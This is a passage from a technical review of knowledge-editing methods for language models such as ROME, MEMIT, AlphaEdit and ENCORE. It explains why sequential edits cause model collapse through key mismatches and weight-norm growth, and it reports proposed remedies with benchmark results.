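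When edits are made in sequence, the difference between the original code and r-ROME is much larger. The original code leaves a model that does little better than chance at choosing between the old and new objects. r-ROME keeps nearly all the new facts, but its Neighborhood Score falls to 59.5, compared with about 83 for an unedited GPT-J and about 50 for random choice. The overall score of 80.2 understates this drop because two of its three components are nearly perfect. The correction prevents the sudden break but does not prevent the slower damage from accumulating edits, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

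The correction also fails to write many of the facts that used to cause a collapse. For these facts, C-ROME's success rate was 5% on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J, compared with more than 90% on normal edits. In the two-dimensional example, the published formula ties the fact to the averaged key (1, 0), so the output for the bare key (0.01, 1) moves by only 1% of the intended change. The model stays intact, but the edit has little effect when the subject opens the prompt. The same problem may explain why MEMIT wrote so few of the hard facts into GPT-2 XL, since it also averages its keys over prefixes.

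Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by also putting random text before the prompt at test time. Success then rose to 100% on both GPT models, although only 17% of paraphrases worked on GPT-2 XL and 33% on GPT-J, compared with 42% and 50% for normal edits. This demonstrates the cause, but it is an awkward fix because users of the edited model would have to add the text whenever such a subject comes first. It did not help with Llama 2's collapse cases, where the success rate was only 13%.

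p-ROME has the opposite weakness. In the example, it writes the fact perfectly for the bare key but moves the output for the averaged key by only about 1% of the intended change. The fact would appear when the subject opens a text and mostly vanish elsewhere. Even across ordinary edits to GPT-2 XL, p-ROME's Paraphrase Score was 88.7, compared with 95.8 for r-ROME.

### Collapses in 2026 and attempts to reverse them

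The original version of ROME remained available after the correction. Many researchers run editing methods through EasyEdit, an open-source library. In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers to adopt the new code, and they agreed to add it as r-ROME. Researchers who selected plain ROME would therefore not automatically get the correction. By June 2024, a user had filed a bug report about "R-ROME" on EasyEdit's issue page. EasyEdit's news for November 2024 mentions fixes to unspecified "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT, so the library's history alone doesn't show which formula later studies used.

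Two papers from 2026 used plain ROME through EasyEdit and still saw models collapse. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) tested 1,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The same four edits collapsed both models. Their subjects were "Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay", all single words at the start of the prompt. The "Arthur" edit, which moves a place from Illinois to California, is also one of the published HardCF examples. The collapse rate of 0.4% also matches the 2024 results.

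Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the relations may be the cause, since all four facts concern twin cities or locations, which connect many places to one another. The key mismatch is a better explanation because it accounts for the one-word subjects, and the 2024 collapses also involved companies, television shows and software. Caddeo and colleagues very probably used the uncorrected formula.

They mainly wanted to know whether a second edit can undo the first. For each fact, they used the same method to write the true object back, without restoring any saved weights. This usually worked. After the second ROME edit, the models preferred the true object on 99.9% of the main prompts, and perplexity typically stayed within 0.1% of its original value. But none of the four collapsed cases recovered. The table gives perplexities averaged over the two models.

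| Subject | After the edit | After the reverse edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1,380,000 | 75,000 |
| Moscow | 1,610,000 | 418,000 |
| Arthur | 27,600 | 17,800,000 |
| Bay | 19,300 | 124,000 |

This is unsurprising if the code was uncorrected, because the reverse edit has the same one-word subject in the same position and can produce another oversized update. MEMIT caused no collapses in this study, either when writing facts or when reversing them.

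Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, had more success by removing weights. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits to set about 10% of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL to zero. On 1,700 held-out edits, the mask restored the model's preference for the original object in 82% of cases. It works largely by removing later layers' excess attention to the edited subject. Keeping the mask in place during ROME editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%.

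The mask also repaired most of the damage from collapses. In the worst case, it reduced GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 21.8 million to 55, which is still about three times the unedited model's 17.8. Two milder collapses, with perplexities of about 1,200 and 1,100, came down to 32. But the mask is designed to remove the new fact along with the damage, so it can help recover a broken model but doesn't make the edit work. If the original matrix is still available, restoring it is better because that undoes a ROME edit exactly.

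## How damage builds up over many edits

Correcting ROME's code stops single edits from breaking a model, but a long series of edits still gradually degrades it. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli measured this decline in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, using the same 1,000-edit runs in which they discovered disabling edits.

During each run, the researchers checked whether new edits worked, how many earlier edits the model had forgotten, and how well it did on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising grammatical sentences. Each task used only 200 examples, so differences of a few points could be noise.

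At first, ROME wrote nearly every new fact successfully, but the Neighborhood Score fell, GLUE scores drifted down and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Every edit had a different subject, so each lost fact was a side effect of edits to other subjects. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli call this phase "gradual forgetting" and the abrupt break after it "catastrophic forgetting". With constrained fine-tuning, the model lost earlier edits much faster than with ROME but never broke abruptly.

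The code correction removes ROME's abrupt break but leaves the gradual decline, as r-ROME's loss of specificity showed.

MEMIT's formula never had the mismatch, but GPT-J still went through both phases under it and broke after about 1,400 edits. MEMIT caused the model to forget roughly a third as many facts as ROME did, though it also failed to write some facts in the first place. The edits at which GPT-J broke did no such damage to a fresh model, so the cause must be what had built up from earlier edits. GPT-J kept its GLUE scores under MEMIT, while GPT-2 XL lost the ability to spot paraphrases long before it broke. Losing earlier edits and losing general skills are therefore partly separate failures.

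In both methods, the edited weights moved steadily away from their original values, then jumped when the model broke. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli suggest that the other layers, which were trained to work with the original layer, eventually can't correctly process the edited layer's output.

### Edited layers that drown out the rest

In a 2025 study of lifelong editing, Gupta and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, 100 per update, and examined the norms of the edited weight matrices in layers 4 to 8. A matrix's norm is a measure of its overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under MEMIT, the norms grew to more than 10 times their original values. They only doubled under AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that confines each change to directions that ordinary keys barely use and also protects the keys of earlier edits.

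A larger matrix produces longer output vectors, which matters because a transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers:

final vector = initial vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

If one term grows much longer than the others, the sum points almost in that term's direction. For example, (10, 0) + (0, 10) points halfway between its two terms. If the first term were ten times longer, the sum would point within 6 degrees of it.

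In the unedited Llama 3, the MLP in layer 8 supplied about 1% of the combined length of these outputs. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%, leaving little room for information from the rest of the model. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" because the edits succeed partly by increasing the influence of the edited layers.

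The ENCORE method combines two remedies. One is early stopping, which addresses overconfidence in edited facts. It ends the search for the new value once the new object is the most probable next token after every prefixed prompt. On Llama 3, this lowered the average probability of MEMIT's new facts from 0.77 to 0.41 and cut editing time by about 60%.

The other remedy adds a penalty, λₙ‖Ŵ − W‖², to MEMIT's objective. The solution still has a closed form:

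Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The new term, λₙI, restrains the change in every direction, including directions that ordinary text rarely uses, where λC restrains it only weakly. The table shows percentage scores for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
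| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

Plain MEMIT performs no better than chance. The norm penalty accounts for most of the improvement, which supports the view that oversized weights cause much of the damage. ENCORE also kept the model's average score on six general tests close to its original level. The penalty helped much less when Gupta and colleagues added it to AlphaEdit or batched ROME.

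### A feedback loop in the weight norm

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the norm grows faster and faster. They start from ROME's update with C set to the identity matrix:

ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Here v_old = Wk is the value the matrix returns before the edit, and v_new is the value the edit writes. The squared norm of the edited matrix expands like any square:

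‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Substituting the update gives

⟨W, ΔW⟩ = v_old · (v_new − v_old) / ‖k‖²

‖ΔW‖² = ‖v_new − v_old‖² / ‖k‖²

and the cross terms cancel, leaving

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The norm therefore grows whenever an edit writes a longer vector than the one it replaces. For other choices of C, the same identity holds for the rescaled matrix WC^(1/2). The identity is exact for ROME's update but approximate for MEMIT's, which doesn't write v_new exactly.

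The feedback comes from the new values, which get longer as the weights grow and then make the weights larger still. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured vector lengths at several points during editing and found that both ‖v_new‖² and ‖v_old‖² rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², but ‖v_new‖² rose faster. As a result, each edit adds a roughly constant percentage to ‖W‖², which therefore grows roughly exponentially.

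Suppose the squared norm grows by 1% per edit, a figure chosen only for illustration. The norm would then be about 1.6 times its original value after 100 edits, 7 times after 400, and 145 times after 1,000. Because this kind of growth starts slowly and later becomes very large, gradual and catastrophic forgetting could be two stages of one process. The norms measured during MEMIT editing of Llama 3 and GPT-J did grow roughly exponentially.

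The proposed remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, keeps the direction of each new value, v_new, but rescales it to a fixed length, which is typical of 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model. If the weights grow, v_old gets longer while v_new does not, so later edits add less to the weight norm and can even reduce it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the remedy by applying CounterFact edits one at a time. They defined the collapse point as the first checkpoint where the overall score is 60 or lower.

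| Model and method | Collapse point | Collapse point with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 400 edits | 1,500 edits |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 4,000 edits | none in about 21,000 edits |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,600 edits | 3,200 edits |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 17,000 edits | none in about 21,000 edits |

In single-edit tests on Llama 3, MEMIT wrote 98.2% of facts successfully with or without rescaling, so rescaling doesn't work by weakening each edit. But models edited with MEMIT still collapse eventually even with rescaling, so limiting the length of new values is not enough on its own.

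The effect of edit order is further evidence that large values cause the collapse. When the edits with the largest values came first, MEMIT's overall score on Llama 3 after 300 edits was 51.5, compared with 85.9 in the usual order. With rescaling, the score was 90.9 with the largest values first and 90.6 in the usual order.

ENCORE's penalty seems to slow the loop but not stop it. On a longer series of real Wikidata changes, applied one at a time, ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 edits. After 32,541 edits, its average score was 3.8%, compared with 63.5% when Liu, Zhu and colleagues added rescaling.

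### Making sequential edits match a batch

MEMIT does much less damage when it writes thousands of facts at once than when it writes them one by one. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method treats earlier edits. Call the gap between a fact's target value and the matrix's output the residual, r. A sequential edit adds rkᵀA⁻¹ to the weights, where A is a matrix built from keys:

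- **Ignoring earlier edits:** In a plain MEMIT sequence, A contains only ordinary keys and the current key. Every step can be equally large, so the bound on the weight norm grows linearly with the number of edits.
- **Protecting earlier keys:** In AlphaEdit and similar methods, A also includes the keys of all earlier edits. Because A grows with each edit, step t is at most a constant divided by t, and the bound grows logarithmically.
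- **Matching the batch:** The method of Liu, Liu and colleagues makes the total change equal to what a batch edit would produce, (Σ rkᵀ)A⁻¹. The sum grows in proportion to the number of edits while A⁻¹ shrinks at the same rate, so the bound stays constant.

A one-dimensional example from their proof shows the difference. Every key is 1, the ordinary keys contribute 1 to A, and every residual is 1.

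| Rule | Total change after t edits | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring earlier edits | t/2 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Protecting earlier keys | 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1) | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Matching the batch | t/(t + 1) | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

The linear bounds and the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found rest on different assumptions, so they need not conflict. The bounds require that keys and residuals never exceed a fixed size. In the feedback account, the target values grow with the weights. If the residuals grow in proportion too, each step is larger than the last and the bounds no longer apply.

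Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their bounds can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. In their experiments with a version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits. A logarithmic bound with fixed constants would rule out such a rise. The bounds are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting when one will fail.

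The batch-equivalent rule avoids the feedback by calculating each fact's key and residual from the original model, so changes to the weights can't inflate them. With Δ for the total change so far, and MEMIT's usual weighting of new facts, each edit adds

(r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

The term Δk is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for this key. Subtracting it prevents the new edit from adding its full residual on top of that change.

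On Qwen3 8B, the new object was the most probable answer for 98.8% of facts after 1,000 single edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. In the layer that changed most, the weight norm rose from 170 to 212. With batch editing, the figure for new objects was also 91.3% after 10,000 edits.

This exact match requires recomputing the full change from the original weights at every step and editing each layer independently. A faster version that updates its previous result accumulated rounding errors and reached only 81.2%. Standard MEMIT edits layers in order, so each change affects the next. Under that procedure, success was 89.7% with targets from the original model and 93.8% with targets from the current, edited model, compared with 92.1% for the batch. Calculating targets from the edited model is therefore not always harmful, at least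 over 10,000 edits.

### Which directions change, and how updates scale

The norm measures how much a matrix has grown but not which of its functions have changed. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied these changes with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input-output mappings ranked by strength. Keeping only the strongest mappings, which accounted for 5% of total strength, recovered about 63% of Llama 3 8B's performance on GLUE tasks. Random changes of equal size did far more damage when they affected strong mappings than weak ones.

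Over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits, the edited weight matrix's strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals, while GLUE performance collapsed. This fits with the growth in the matrix's norm, since large enough additions to a matrix replace its strongest directions with their own. The study that reported this rotation proposes REVIVE, which removes the parts of each update that involve the original matrix's strongest directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT reached 83.5% efficacy on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3.

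Earlier edits can also help later ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN, which calculate updates differently from ROME and MEMIT. These methods normalise the gradients behind each update using a running average and spread from all edits so far. Performance collapsed without this step. The second half of a series of edits worked better when the model had already received the first half, because the earlier edits improved the running estimates used for normalisation.

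That result comes from updates of about 100 edits each. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied nearly 21,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, UltraEdit's efficacy was 60% and RLEdit's was 65%, and both had Neighborhood Scores below 50%.

### Specificity after avoiding collapse

Even methods that avoid collapse lose much of their specificity. The table shows Liu, Zhu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

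| CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| One, AlphaEdit with rescaling | 99.0 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| 10,000, AlphaEdit with rescaling | 98.9 | 85.5 | 64.6 |
| 20,877, AlphaEdit with rescaling | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| 20,877, AlphaEdit alone | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |

A single edit lowers the score by about three points, so most of the loss builds up over many edits. Random choice would score about 50, so the final 60.4 keeps only about a quarter of the unedited model's advantage over chance. On GPT-J, the Neighborhood Score fell from 83.7 to 60.8. Qwen2.5 7B kept more of its specificity, with its score falling from 86.2 to 73.2, but its edits carried over to only 55% of paraphrases.

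Rescaling limits the size of each change but doesn't stop keys from overlapping, so thousands of small side effects can add up without the weights growing very large.

Other methods score higher on specificity, but their edits often fail or don't carry over to paraphrases. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a method called LyapLock had a Neighborhood Score of 70.4 but an efficacy of only 37.4%. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, scored 88.4, but its edits carried over to only 10% of paraphrases.

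Batch-equivalent editing may do better, although Liu, Liu and colleagues measured locality differently. On Llama 3, the AlphaEdit version scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, compared with 21.6% for GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged. This suggests little loss, but the test provides almost no information about the other prompts, which even a model with its original weights fails. On Qwen3 8B, the MEMIT version's locality fell from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000, a loss of about a fifth. None of these tests uses prompts that contain an edited subject, where leakage is usually worse.
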